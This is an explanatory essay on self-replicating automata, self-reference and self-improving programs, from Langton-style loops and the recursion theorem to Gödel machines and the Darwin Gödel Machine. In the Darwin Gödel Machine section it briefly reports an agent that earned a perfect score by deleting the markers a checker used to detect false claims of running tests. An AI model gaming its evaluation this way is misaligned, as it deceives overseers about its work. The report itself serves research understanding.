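Langton's loop only reproduces, which limits its interest for an engineer. Tempesti's loop, from 1995, was meant to do other work as well. In Langton's design, signals have to drive the arm forward cell by cell. Tempesti made the arm advance by default, so the loop only has to signal when to turn. This takes four cells of the loop and leaves the rest free to hold a program. Each new loop receives a copy of the program when it is ready. In one demonstration, each loop wrote out LSL, the initials of Tempesti's laboratory.

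Tempesti's loop can compute, but not universally, because its program and data both have to fit inside a loop of fixed size. A universal computer needs memory that can keep growing. Perrier and colleagues solved this by attaching two columns of cells to the bottom of a loop like Langton's. One column holds a program, and the other is a data tape that grows downwards as needed. The programs use six kinds of instruction, which are enough for universal computation: print 0, print 1, move up, move down, stop, and jump to another instruction if the current square holds a 1.

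This required a more complicated world, with 63 states for each cell. A complete rule would need an entry for each combination of five cells, nearly a billion entries, but only 8,503 combinations involve a change. The system was small enough to simulate from beginning to end. For example, its designers gave it a program that checks whether every left bracket in an expression has a matching right bracket. No controller with a fixed memory can do this for expressions of any length, because it might have to keep track of any number of open brackets, which following a building tape never requires.

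In this machine, the loop copies itself, then the program, then the data, and only after that does the parent run the program. The loop doesn't use the universal computer to reproduce, so it would reproduce just as well if the program were nonsense. Perrier and colleagues deliberately left out universal construction, because it had made von Neumann's and Codd's machines so big. Their loop can compute anything a computer can, but it can build only more loops like itself.

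The results of the computation also don't affect the offspring. Sipper and Reggia say the main limitation of these loops is that the program passes unchanged from parent to child, so every loop in the colony carries out the same instructions. In 1998 Hui-Hsien Chou and Reggia made loops that carried different information, and used them to look for values that would make a logical formula true. This is a useful task, but it didn't involve searching for better loops.

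### What a computer adds

So copying does not require universal computation. A machine may still need it to do more with a description than follow it.

Suppose a robot has six identical legs, each with 200 parts. A tape for the simple builder has to list all 1,200 parts, and anyone who wants longer legs has to make the same change in six places. A more convenient tape would describe the leg once and specify six copies, but the builder would then have to return to the description for each leg and count to six. If the tape also specified that each pair of legs should be a tenth shorter than the pair in front, the builder would have to do arithmetic. A builder with a universal computer could handle any rule of this sort that a computer can follow, by working out the full list of parts first and building from that. Codd noted this possibility of computing on the tape before construction begins.

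Besides saving tape, the short description affects what random changes do to the robot. A change that lengthens one leg in the long list produces a robot that limps, but the same change in the short description lengthens all six legs, which might be an improvement. Taylor reports that von Neumann thought a tape should give the successive steps for building a machine instead of listing its pieces and how they fit together. Taylor thinks one advantage of such a recipe is that changes to it can have effects of very different sizes, from a small adjustment to a complete rearrangement. What a machine can easily turn into therefore depends on the language of its description as well as on the machine.

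The language in which the tape is written can change. The constructor interprets the tape, but the tape also describes the constructor, so an altered tape can produce an offspring that reads tapes differently. Von Neumann expected any such offspring to be sterile. The artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin disagreed, and used the term "genetic relativism" for the idea that the meaning of a description depends on the machine that reads it and can evolve along with that machine.

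McMullin and colleagues tested the idea in Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves in a shared computer memory. They started with a program that built its offspring from a coded description, using a table to translate each word. The description also encoded the table, so a mutation could change it. Some descendants had altered tables and still bred true, although one might expect most such changes to be fatal. As a check, the researchers put the description from one of these descendants into the original ancestor. The ancestor couldn't produce the descendant because it translated the description with the old table.

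The experiment shows that the language of description can change without destroying the lineage. McMullin and colleagues didn't claim that their changes made any important difference to what could evolve, since swapping one word for another is a very simple change of language. Such a swap needs only a table, so even here a universal computer isn't strictly necessary. With a universal computer, the tape could begin with a program for translating a new language, followed by a description in that language. The machine could then adopt any language that a program can translate, not just those a table can handle, with no change to its body.

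The computer could be on the robot or in an office a thousand miles away. If somebody else's computer worked out the full list of 1,200 parts, the simple builder could make exactly the same robot from it. But producing new descriptions for a purpose still requires a computer somewhere, and a universal one is not confined to a fixed list of design methods.

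## Is a universal computer enough?

A machine can reproduce without a universal computer, and having one may not be enough for it to reproduce. In 1948 von Neumann noted that Turing's machines were too narrow for his purpose because they output a tape of zeros and ones, and he needed machines that output other machines. He saw no difficulty in principle in making that change. But he was free to choose his parts, and he chose ones that could weld girders or turn blank cells into working components. In a world without such parts, a machine might be able to compute anything computable but unable to build anything.

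In *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (October 2025), Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová constructed a cellular automaton in which a universal computer can run but no pattern can replicate. Both "universal" and "replicate" are hard to define on a grid, so much of their work went into defining them.

### Local and global universality

A cellular automaton has no designated input and no built-in point at which it stops with an answer. A proof that it computes therefore has to specify how to translate a Turing machine's tape into a starting pattern, how many steps to run, and how to translate the resulting pattern back.

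```
tape  →  encode  →  run the grid  →  decode  →  the tape one Turing-machine step later
```

The translation can do the computing itself. Cotler and colleagues give the example of a row of cells that only adds a 1 to a line of 1s at every step. The encoder writes a problem for a universal computer beside the line. The decoder counts the 1s, runs the universal computer on the problem for that many steps, and gives the result. Under a careless definition, this row of cells would count as a universal computer, although the decoder does all the computing.

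They therefore limit how long the encoder and decoder may take and how much of the grid they may use. A grid that can imitate a universal Turing machine within these limits is *locally universal*. Rule 110 is locally universal because its translation time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tape's length. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2026) also defines a system's computation by maps between its behaviour and that of an abstract machine.

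A *globally universal* grid can imitate any other cellular automaton with the same number of dimensions. Each cell of the imitated automaton corresponds to a block of cells in the grid, and all the blocks work at the same time. Global universality is enough for self-replication. For example, Conway's Game of Life is globally universal, so it can imitate von Neumann's grid, and von Neumann's machine can reproduce inside the imitation.

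That argument doesn't cover automata with a single row of cells, because von Neumann's machine is two-dimensional. It builds its offspring above and to the right of itself, so each generation sits higher than the last. Cotler and colleagues redesigned the constructing arm to reach past the end of the tape and then down, which puts each offspring level with its parent. All the generations then fit into a strip at most 2,000 cells high. If we treat each column of the strip as one cell with 29^2000 possible states, the strip becomes a single row.

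### A world that computes but cannot replicate

Non-trivial self-replication has no agreed definition, so Cotler and colleagues used a mild condition that they think any good definition would include. The starting grid must have a simple repeating background everywhere outside a finite region. The number of copies of the pattern must grow without limit but be finite each time they are counted, which excludes backgrounds that already contain infinitely many copies. The pattern must also change over time, which excludes Burks's spreading "on" cell. Langton's loop meets the condition, which allows copies to be rotated and parents to die.

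Their automaton is a single row. Each cell holds a tape symbol and may also hold a head and an arrow. A head follows the rules of a universal Turing machine. When it moves on, it leaves an arrow in the old cell that points the way it went. Two more rules make heads halt:

- if two heads are in neighbouring cells, both halt;
- if a head is about to enter a cell whose arrow points in the direction the head is moving, it halts.

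A lone head on a row that starts without arrows never halts for either reason, because it has no other head to meet and the arrows in its trail always point towards it. For example, after it moves from cell 5 to cell 6, the arrow in cell 5 points right, so the head can move back to cell 5. It therefore works as an ordinary universal computer.

Now suppose head P starts in cell 10 and head Q in cell 20, and Q travels left.

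1. If P is still in cell 10, Q halts in cell 11, because the two are neighbours.
2. If P has moved to the right, Q meets it on the way and both halt.
3. If P has moved to the left, it has left an arrow in cell 10 that points left, so Q halts in cell 11.

Q can never reach cell 10 or, for the same reason, the starting cell of the next head on its right. Each head stays between the starting cells of its two neighbours forever, and no head can read what another has written. Cotler and colleagues call this world "non-talking heads".

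The rules move heads but never make new ones. A cell changes only if a head is in it or moves into it, so a pattern that keeps changing needs a head. If the starting row has ten heads, the number of active patterns can't grow without limit.

A replicator can't get around this by using heads already in the background, say one every hundred cells, because each head stays in its own stretch and the starting pattern can affect only the nearest ones. Farther out, the background behaves as it would without the pattern. Any copies that appear there come from the background, in infinite numbers, and the condition excludes them.

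If a lone head wrote out its own rules a million times, there would still be only one head, along with a million inert texts. Cotler and colleagues make this point about programs that print their own text, which copy a description of the mechanism but not the mechanism itself. Sayama similarly contrasts a self-printing program, which stops once it has produced a static text, with a self-replicating constructor, whose product starts constructing in turn.

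The lone head, being universal, could simulate von Neumann's grid on its tape, including thousands of reproducing machines. But it would have to update every cell of every machine in turn, so each machine would run more slowly as their number grew. Cotler and colleagues discuss a similar slowdown in another simulation and conclude that such copies fail their condition because no pattern of activity stays the same as the population grows. Whether the simulated machines have reproduced depends partly on how reproduction is defined, but an engineer who needs a second physical robot can't use a simulated one.

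### The hierarchy, and Rule 110

Cotler and colleagues show that every globally universal automaton can host a universal self-replicator, and that every automaton that can host one is locally universal. They also show that neither converse is true.

| Automaton | Locally universal | Hosts a universal self-replicator | Globally universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-talking heads | Yes | No | No |
| A certain reversible automaton in three dimensions | Yes | Yes | No |
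| Game of Life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule 110 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Another rule can undo every step of a reversible automaton, so the automaton never loses information. This means it can't imitate an automaton that wipes its whole grid to zeros in one step, so it isn't globally universal. But Tommaso Toffoli had shown that a three-dimensional reversible automaton can imitate any two-dimensional automaton, including von Neumann's.

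Cotler and colleagues conjecture that Rule 110 can host a universal self-replicator, which would make it by far the simplest rule known to host one. They suspect that a modest extension of the existing proof of its universality might be enough to show this. Proving that Rule 110 isn't globally universal would be harder in one way, because the proof would have to exclude every possible encoding.

They also describe local universality as necessary for non-trivial self-replication, but this follows from their definition, which counts an automaton as "universally self-replicating" only if it is locally universal and can host a replicator. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out simpler replicators in worlds that can't compute universally, and they think non-trivial replication may be more common than universal computation. The negative result about non-talking heads is stronger, since that world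 excludes even a replicator as simple as Langton's loop.

### Why building differs from computing

Our world is not like non-talking heads, because bacteria reproduce in it. But even here, building takes abilities that computing doesn't. Sayama describes two differences between building and computing.

A computer can be separate from the symbols it handles, as a Turing machine's head is separate from its tape. A constructor must be made of the same parts it handles and obey the same physical laws. *Self-Reproducing Ideas* calls Turing's separation "unphysical", since a real computer's memory and processor are both made of transistors. Even so, a program can run on transistors without being able to make one.

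The other difference is that a universal computer can do the work of every other computer, while a universal constructor is universal only for its own set of products and can't necessarily do the work of other constructors. McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, likewise says that a "universal" set of machines, unlike a universal set of computations, depends heavily on context. Sayama lists it as an open problem whether any one model of construction could emulate all the others.

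Sayama adds that the two kinds of universality become more similar if a constructor can make other constructors. It can then do another constructor's job by building that constructor and letting it work. For example, a factory that can't cast metal could still get metal cast by building a foundry, if a foundry is among the things it can build.

### What a robot needs besides a computer

Suppose a walking robot carries an ordinary computer. The computer can run any design procedure that fits in its memory, but the design still needs a builder and parts. If the arm can bolt struts together but can't wind a motor, a better program might find a design that needs no new motors. The program still can't make the arm move in ways its joints don't allow.

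The computer also needs measurements. Suppose two identical robots work in different warehouses, one with a dry floor and the other with a wet one, and each floor needs a different foot. If the robots have the same data and no sensors, their computers will design the same foot, which will be wrong for at least one of the floors. More computing won't help, because the robots have to press a foot against the floor and measure how much it slips.

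Time is also limited. A robot body made of 100 blocks, each of which can be empty, rigid, soft or a muscle, has 4^100 possible designs, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A program that simulates them all and keeps the best is easy to write and certain to finish, but at a billion billion bodies a second, it would take about 5 × 10^34 years. A universal computer can also run much better methods, but being universal doesn't give it those methods.

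### Rosen's paradox of self-reproduction

Some theorists have argued that computers also lack something that no sensor or arm could add. In 1959 the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the idea of a self-reproducing machine was paradoxical. He treated a machine as a function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. To define a function, you must first specify its possible outputs. If a machine can produce itself, the function is one of its own possible outputs, so you can't specify those outputs until you have already defined the function.

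The systems theorist Lars Löfgren replied in 1968 that ordinary logic doesn't settle whether such functions exist. One can, without contradiction, add axioms under which they do. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Löfgren accepted Rosen's proof but held that self-reproduction could be consistent if one specified it from a separate set of axioms outside the machine.

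A simpler answer is that a machine on von Neumann's grid is a finite arrangement of cells, not a function. We can list all such arrangements before considering what any of them does. The constructor is one of them, and its behaviour is a function from tapes to arrangements, which is not circular. The constructor has also run on ordinary computers, which would have been impossible if its design were contradictory.

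Rubin and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Rosen, say his result shows that von Neumann's machine is an inconsistent model *of living systems*, partly because it rests on confusing a universal computer with a universal constructor. That is a different objection, closer to Rosen's later work.

### Are organisms computable?

In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen described an organism as a system that produces every component it uses to make other components. A factory buys its machine tools from other factories, but a cell makes its own enzymes and whatever makes those enzymes. He called this "closure to efficient causation".

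*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* (2010) gives a small chemical model of the idea. Three substances, S, T and U, come from outside. S and T combine into ST with the help of a catalyst, STU. STU doesn't last forever, but ST and U combine to make more of it with the help of a second catalyst, SU. S and U combine to make SU, again with the help of STU. The system therefore makes all its own catalysts from the outside materials.

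Rosen claimed that no Turing machine could compute a complete model of such a system, because tracing what makes each catalyst eventually leads back to that catalyst. If he was right, a computer might be unable to fully model robots that make all their own tools, and perhaps unable to design them.

Several critics have disputed the claim. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote Rosen's scheme in the lambda calculus, a notation that can express exactly what Turing machines can compute. They handled the circle with recursion, in which a definition refers to itself. Defenders of Rosen replied that this version left out a distinction between the products of metabolism in general and those that act as catalysts, as Gatherer and Galpin (2013) report in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*.

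Mossio and colleagues also objected that Rosen's definition of "computable" was non-standard because it required a machine to halt even on inputs for which the function has no value. This objection looks weaker, because the definition that *Closing the Loop* (2024) quotes from *Life Itself* requires halting only on inputs in the function's domain, as is standard.

Others have criticized Rosen's mathematics. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that the step that closes the circle doesn't follow from the rest of his model and should count as an assumption. *Integral Biomathics* describes a review concluding that Rosen's central proof, that living systems are not mechanisms, is wrong.

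Gatherer and Galpin simulated a version of the system with three reactions. In some runs, the numbers of molecules settled and the reactions continued, while in others everything stopped. With some settings, chance alone could decide between the two outcomes. They didn't claim to have refuted Rosen. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie had already rejected a similar program as a mere simulation, which behaves like the system without the same internal causes.

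*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) credits Louie with a proof that closure is all or nothing, meaning that a system can't reach it gradually by adding mechanical parts. But a proof about an algebraic structure doesn't establish whether a particular cell or factory has that structure.

The disagreement matters less for design than it may seem. Rosen's followers accept that computers can simulate organisms. Rubin and colleagues use "non-computable" to mean that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence. Aircraft designers also lack a full account of the air and rely on simulations that are good enough. Cotler and colleagues add that any simulation of an organism covers a finite region for a finite time at finite resolution, so arguments modelled on Gödel's theorems don't directly apply to it.

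Protein folding is a useful test because Rosen treated the folding of enzymes as a prime example of his closure. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins from their sequences, although Rubin and colleagues take Rosen's view to imply that a protein's folded shape is essentially non-algorithmic. So a computer can often give a designer the shape, even if Rosen was right about what folding is.

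### Gödel's theorem and human designers

The best-known argument that computers can't match people comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to take any set of axioms F that covers basic arithmetic and write a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that this separates minds from machines. A computer that proves theorems follows a fixed program, which corresponds to some F. It can't prove its own G, but a person can see that G is true. The same holds for any other program, so Lucas concluded that no computer is equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer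 can simulate. If so, human engineers might have insights that no design program could match.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had identified the main weakness in 1960. A person can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent, and there is little reason to think anyone could know this about a program complicated enough to match a good mathematician. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas could establish at most that if we are machines, we can't know which machines we are.

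Penrose's later version tries to avoid the problem by starting from mathematicians' confidence that their own reasoning is sound. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this confidence itself leads to the contradiction, whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Turing had pointed out in 1950 that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. He said a person might outdo one machine on its G, but not all machines at once.

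Even if Lucas were right about G, it would take another argument to show that robots can't design robots. Engineers can test whether a leg carries twenty kilograms, and finding one that does doesn't obviously depend on sentences like G. Gödel's theorem does limit what a machine can prove about its successors, but human proofs from fixed axioms have the same kind of limit. If Penrose is right about the brain, a universal computer would not be enough to match a human designer, but engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same physical processes as the brain, and that machine might be enough.

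## How a machine can use and judge its own description

Von Neumann did not design the device that would rewrite the tape. It would have to work on a description of the machine it belongs to and tell useful changes from harmful ones. The first problem was solved for software in 1938, ten years before von Neumann's lecture in Pasadena. The second is harder, and no method can solve it in every case.

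### The recursion theorem

In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that we can write a program as if it had its own full text available. This is the recursion theorem. Let p be any program with two inputs, the text of a program and some further data r. It might count the characters in the text, search it for a word, or simply print it. According to the theorem, there is always a program q that does the same job on its own text:

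```
q(r) = p(q, r)      for every input r
```

On the left, q is running. On the right, the text of q is an input to p. The equals sign means that both sides give the same result or that neither ever finishes.

*Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) notes that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines. When students asked how he had found the proof, he said he just "fiddled around". *Algebra of Self-Expression* (Moss, 2023) gives a version that we can follow in three steps.

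1. Write a program d that takes any program text x and writes out a new program, d(x). When it runs on an input r, the new program first runs x on x's own text. It then does the job p, using the result of that run and r as the two inputs.
2. Run d on its own text, and call the program that comes out q. So q is d(d).
3. Run q on r. By step 1, with d in place of x, q first runs d on d's own text, which produces the text of q. It then does the job p on that text and r.

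The argument isn't circular, because d exists before q does. q doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself, because it contains d and produces its own text when needed. In *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, the computer scientist John Case compares this to a mirror, since the copy appears outside the program, which can then use it like any other data. Case recalls Kleene telling him that he, Kleene, had used the theorem to understand von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. This amazed Case, who had used the machine to understand the theorem.

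### A program that prints itself

If the job p is to print its first input, then q is a program that prints itself. Programmers call such a program a quine. An obvious first attempt is a command to print some fixed text, but the program is then always longer than what it prints, because the text doesn't include the command. research!rsc's *Zip Files All The Way Down* (2010) works through failures of this kind before arriving at a solution in the programming language Python. A version for current Python has two lines:

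```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name `s`. The text is a template for the whole program, with a gap, `%r`, where the template itself belongs. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.

The second line fills the gap and prints the result. In `s % s`, the first s is the template and the second is the text that goes into the gap. Python puts quotation marks around the inserted text and leaves its `\n` and `%%` as they are. The output is therefore the program itself, with `s = ` and the quoted template on the first line and `print(s % s)` on the second. The program uses s both as a template and as text to copy, much as von Neumann's machine uses its tape.

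A small change makes the program print an altered copy:

```
n = 20
s = 'n = %d\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (n + 1, s))'
print(s % (n + 1, s))
```

The template now has a second gap, `%d`, for a number, and the last line fills it with n + 1. The output is the same program except that it begins with `n = 21`. Running that output prints a program that begins with `n = 22`, and so on without end. Moss sets a similar exercise in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, where students must write an endless series of different programs, each of which prints the next.

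This is about the simplest possible self-redesign. If n is the length of a robot's legs in centimetres, and a factory builds a robot from each new version, each generation will have slightly longer legs than the last. After 980 generations the legs will be ten metres long, because nothing in the program checks whether longer legs are useful.

A designer could add a rule that stops the series at 25. Case proved more generally that, for any chosen number of generations, there is a line of self-reproducing machines that reproduces for exactly that long and then ends in a sterile machine. All the machines in the line otherwise have the same abilities. He suggested using this in pest control, by engineering an imported species so that its descendants become sterile after a set number of generations, in case the species itself turns out to be a pest.

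### What the theorem needs

Moschovakis assumes that every computable function has a program in the programming system, and that there is a mechanical way to build an input into a program. For example, given a program that adds two numbers, we can write one that adds 7 to whatever it receives. Ordinary programming languages meet both conditions. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that Turing machines do too, even though their rules don't provide for a program to refer to itself.

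Self-printing alone takes much less. The format behind zip files has in essence two instructions. L4 writes out the next four symbols as they stand, and R4 repeats the last four symbols written. L0 writes nothing. research!rsc gives this program:

| Program | What it writes |
|---|---|
| L0 | |
| L0 | |
| L0 | |
| L4 L0 L0 L0 L4 | L0 L0 L0 L4 |
| R4 | L0 L0 L0 L4 |
| L4 R4 L4 R4 L4 | R4 L4 R4 L4 |
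| R4 | R4 L4 R4 L4 |
| L4 L0 L0 L0 L0 | L0 L0 L0 L0 |

Both columns contain the same twenty symbols from top to bottom. The blog's author, Russ Cox, used this idea to make a zip file that contains itself. In *A Generator for Recursive Zip Files*, Van Mello and Audenaert (2024) name only one other person who had done this, Erling Ellingsen.

The two instructions are far from a universal computer, since they can't add, make a choice or run forever. Moss also found self-printing programs in two small systems of equations, so limited that a computer can always decide whether two expressions in them are equal. A machine that prints its own description therefore need not be able to do anything else with it. The recursion theorem guarantees much more, because p can be any computation, including one that compares the description with a rival one or changes it according to a measurement.

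Using one's own description and choosing between alternatives are separate abilities, even in systems that can compute everything computable. According to Case, James Royer showed that some of these systems have a mechanical way to make programs that use their own text but no mechanical way to combine programs into "if this, do that; otherwise do the other", while others have the second ability but not the first. A system with both can implement every other way of combining programs.

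As a shortcut, a Python program on a real computer can get its own source file from the system, a method that one research!rsc reader called "kind of cheating". The method works perfectly well for engineering, and a robot could likewise read its design from its own disk. So when robots fail to redesign themselves, the reason is not that they can't refer to themselves.

### No general test for a better design

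Suppose a robot that sometimes fails to get back to its charger has written a new control program for itself. The new program counts as better if the robot always gets back, however long it takes. No program can judge every possible redesign by this standard, because it would have to solve the halting problem.

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The recursion theorem gives a quick proof, and *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) uses a similar one for a closely related problem. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program N that obtains its own text and runs H on that text and N's current input. If H's answer is that N will stop, N loops forever. If H's answer is that N will never stop, N stops at once. H is wrong about N either way, so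 H cannot exist.

Now suppose somebody had a program J that could judge every new controller for the robot. Let G be a controller that we know brings the robot back. Take any program P and an input for it, and write this controller:

1. run P on its input and ignore the result;
2. then do whatever G does.

If P stops, the robot waits and then returns to its charger. If P never stops, the robot stands still forever. We could therefore use J's verdict on this controller to decide whether P stops. Since no program can decide that for every P, there is no such J.

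The argument hardly depends on chargers. Henry Rice published the general theorem in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the theorem to self-redesign. If "good enough" means reaching some level of performance, and performance depends only on what the program computes, then no procedure can always tell whether a changed program is good enough.

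Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, proved a parallel result, that no detector can correctly classify every program as copying itself or not. As Sayama summarises the argument, someone could build the detector into a program that copies itself exactly when the detector classifies it as one that doesn't, so the detector would be wrong about that program. Sayama points out that the same argument works for any other behaviour. People still use virus scanners, because a scanner that recognises many known viruses is useful even if it misses some.

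A designer can still judge many things about a redesign despite Rice's theorem. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the text itself, so a program can easily check whether a redesign is shorter than the original. It doesn't cover tests with a time limit either, so we can find out whether the robot gets back within an hour in a given simulation by running the simulation for an hour. Nor does it rule out a judge that may answer "don't know". And because the theorem is about all programs at once, it doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular one. For instance, we can prove that each version of the leg program prints a leg one centimetre longer than its own.

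A robot's computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could determine whether its program will ever stop. They could run the program until it stopped or until the computer's entire memory returned to an earlier state, after which the program would repeat forever. But even a small computer has so many possible states that this could take vastly longer than the age of the universe.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses similar reasoning to argue that no computable procedure can reliably certify that a system has general intelligence, and that plans for self-improvement are ill-posed if they rely on a system certifying its own general intelligence. The argument holds for a procedure that has to give the correct answer for every possible system. But a machine that redesigns itself only has to judge the redesigns it considers, and it can restrict itself to ones it knows how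 to check. Human engineers do much the same when they avoid designs they can't analyse.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, named after Kurt Gödel, to change its own software only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the machine starts with a problem solver, which does its ordinary work, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful changes to the software. The proof searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment, and the rewards and costs of different outcomes. The axioms also define the machine's utility, which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

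The proof searcher tries out ways of building proofs, starting with short ones. It looks for a proof that making a certain rewrite at a certain time will give the machine higher utility than not making it. If it finds one before that time has passed, the machine makes the rewrite. The rewrite can replace almost anything, including the problem solver and the proof searcher, but not the hardware's record of time and inputs.

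The proof has to show that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search, since the machine may find a better rewrite later. It isn't enough to show that the new program is better than the old one. Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made this way is optimal in that sense, provided the axioms are consistent and can express the utility. But consistent axioms can still be false. If they wrongly describe the floor as dry, the machine could prove that smooth feet are best and then slip.

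Because of this caution, the machine has to ignore every useful change that it can't prove useful. Suppose a wider stance would stop a robot from falling over on gravel. The axioms may include probabilities, so the robot doesn't need certainty about gravel, only a proof that the wider stance would be better on average. But if nothing in the axioms connects its experience of falling with the width of its stance, no such proof exists, and the robot will keep falling over. In other cases a proof exists but is too long to find in time.

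The machine can change its axioms, but any replacements must be "theorems derivable from the original axioms", a condition of Schmidhuber's that Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) quote in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*. They conclude that the machine can never get beyond what follows from its starting axioms. That is a fair description of its proofs, though new observations can still change which actions those axioms support.

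Another difficulty arises when the successor will also act on proofs. To be sure of the successor's later decisions, the machine would ideally prove that whatever its axioms prove is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent system of this kind can't, in general, prove this about itself. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis of this obstacle by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, and respond by requiring only approximate trust in the successor over a limited number of steps.

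### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, drops the requirement of proof. It redesigns a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software. The language model is trained on huge amounts of text. Ordinary code around the model gives it instructions and lets it open files, edit them and run tests. The agent's job is to edit code, so it can also edit this surrounding code.

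The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one, and repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that scored well and that have few offspring so far.
2. A language model goes through records of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

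Keeping weaker agents in the archive matters because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better design later. A system that always built on its best agent would lose those lines of development.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step in which the agent produces several solutions and chooses among them. The best agent also beat the original when the researchers substituted a different language model, so the improvements weren't specific to one model.

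The agents never changed the language model they ran on, the tasks that measured their progress, or the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive. The experiment therefore showed that an agent can improve a large part of its own design when someone else supplies the test, but not that it can decide what counts as better.

Tests can also go wrong in a way that proofs don't. In another experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run software tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false reports.

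Zhang and colleagues describe two successors, which differ mainly in how they judge a change. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do, because an agent can be good at coding tasks and still be a poor starting point for further changes. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), the evaluators develop along with the agents, in separate periods so that the standard stays steady for a while. The evaluators were one of the things that the Darwin Gödel Machine held fixed. Here they can change, although people still had to design the procedure for changing them.

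### Does lasting improvement need a complete self-description?

Jiang Zhang, Bing Yuan and Qian Zhang argue that current systems lack something more basic than a good test, which they call "introspection". A system has introspection if it can obtain a complete description of itself, simulate what that description does, and use the result to change itself. By analogy with von Neumann's complexity threshold, they propose that only a system with introspection can keep improving itself without human help, and they call this the introspection threshold conjecture.

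They use the recursion theorem to construct a program that works in this way. It obtains its own text, simulates itself for at most T steps, scores the outcome, and writes out a changed program:

```
next version = modify( evaluate( simulate( own text, T steps ) ) )
```

Without the limit T, the program would simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, and might never reach the scoring. Sayama finds the same endless chain in Turing's original proof about halting.

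Zhang and colleagues then prove that a program of this form can eventually turn into any other program. It can even replace the code that carries out its changes. To do this, it writes the new code into an unused part of itself, switches to running it, and then overwrites the old code. But the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that goes through all possible texts in order, so it shows which programs the system could reach without showing that it would find a good one.

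Another of their theorems comes closer to the conjecture. Suppose a system can make any change to any part of itself, with no outside source for its own text. One possible change is to alter nothing, which requires the system to write out its entire text correctly, so it must have a way to obtain all of it. A finite text can't contain a full copy of itself along with anything else, so the system must store a description in some other form and expand it, as the two-line Python program does.

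This argument is sound for systems that can change every part of themselves, but lasting improvement may not require that ability. A universal computer can run better programs without ever changing its own rules. A machine could therefore keep the same small core while continuing to improve everything that core runs.

Zhang and colleagues also state two exceptions to the theorem. It doesn't apply if something outside the system supplies its text, or if the changes are random. They regard both as signs that a system is still below the threshold. But whether a file is "outside" depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A robot that reads its design from a disk in its own chest seems no less independent than one that works the design out from a compressed version in its program. Bacteria have kept adapting for billions of years through random mutation and selection, though they never simulate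 the description of themselves that they carry. Evolution is often slow and isn't *directed* self-improvement, but it counts against any general claim that lasting improvement requires introspection.

### What the theorem implies for language models

Zhang and colleagues say that their view of present language models rests on how the models are built and doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They argue that a model has no established way to read or control its own weights while it runs, and that the weights are far too numerous to fit into the text it can consider at one time. They add that because weights are numbers, not symbols, a model could describe itself only approximately, and the errors would build up from one version to the next.

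The point about numbers is weak. A computer stores weights as a finite string of digits and can copy them exactly. Von Neumann's tape copier shows that size isn't a barrier to copying either. An agent with access to the file could also run a training program that changes the weights without reading them all itself. Whether it has that access depends on what its operators allow, which the recursion theorem doesn't address. Predicting what a change to the weights will do is much harder, and a complete copy of the weights doesn't solve that problem.

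They also cite a theorem that proves a limit on what a standard language model can compute when it produces a single word or part of a word. They accept that the model can partly overcome this limit by writing out its reasoning step by step. An agent that can write and run programs can overcome more of it, because it can run a long simulation on an ordinary computer.

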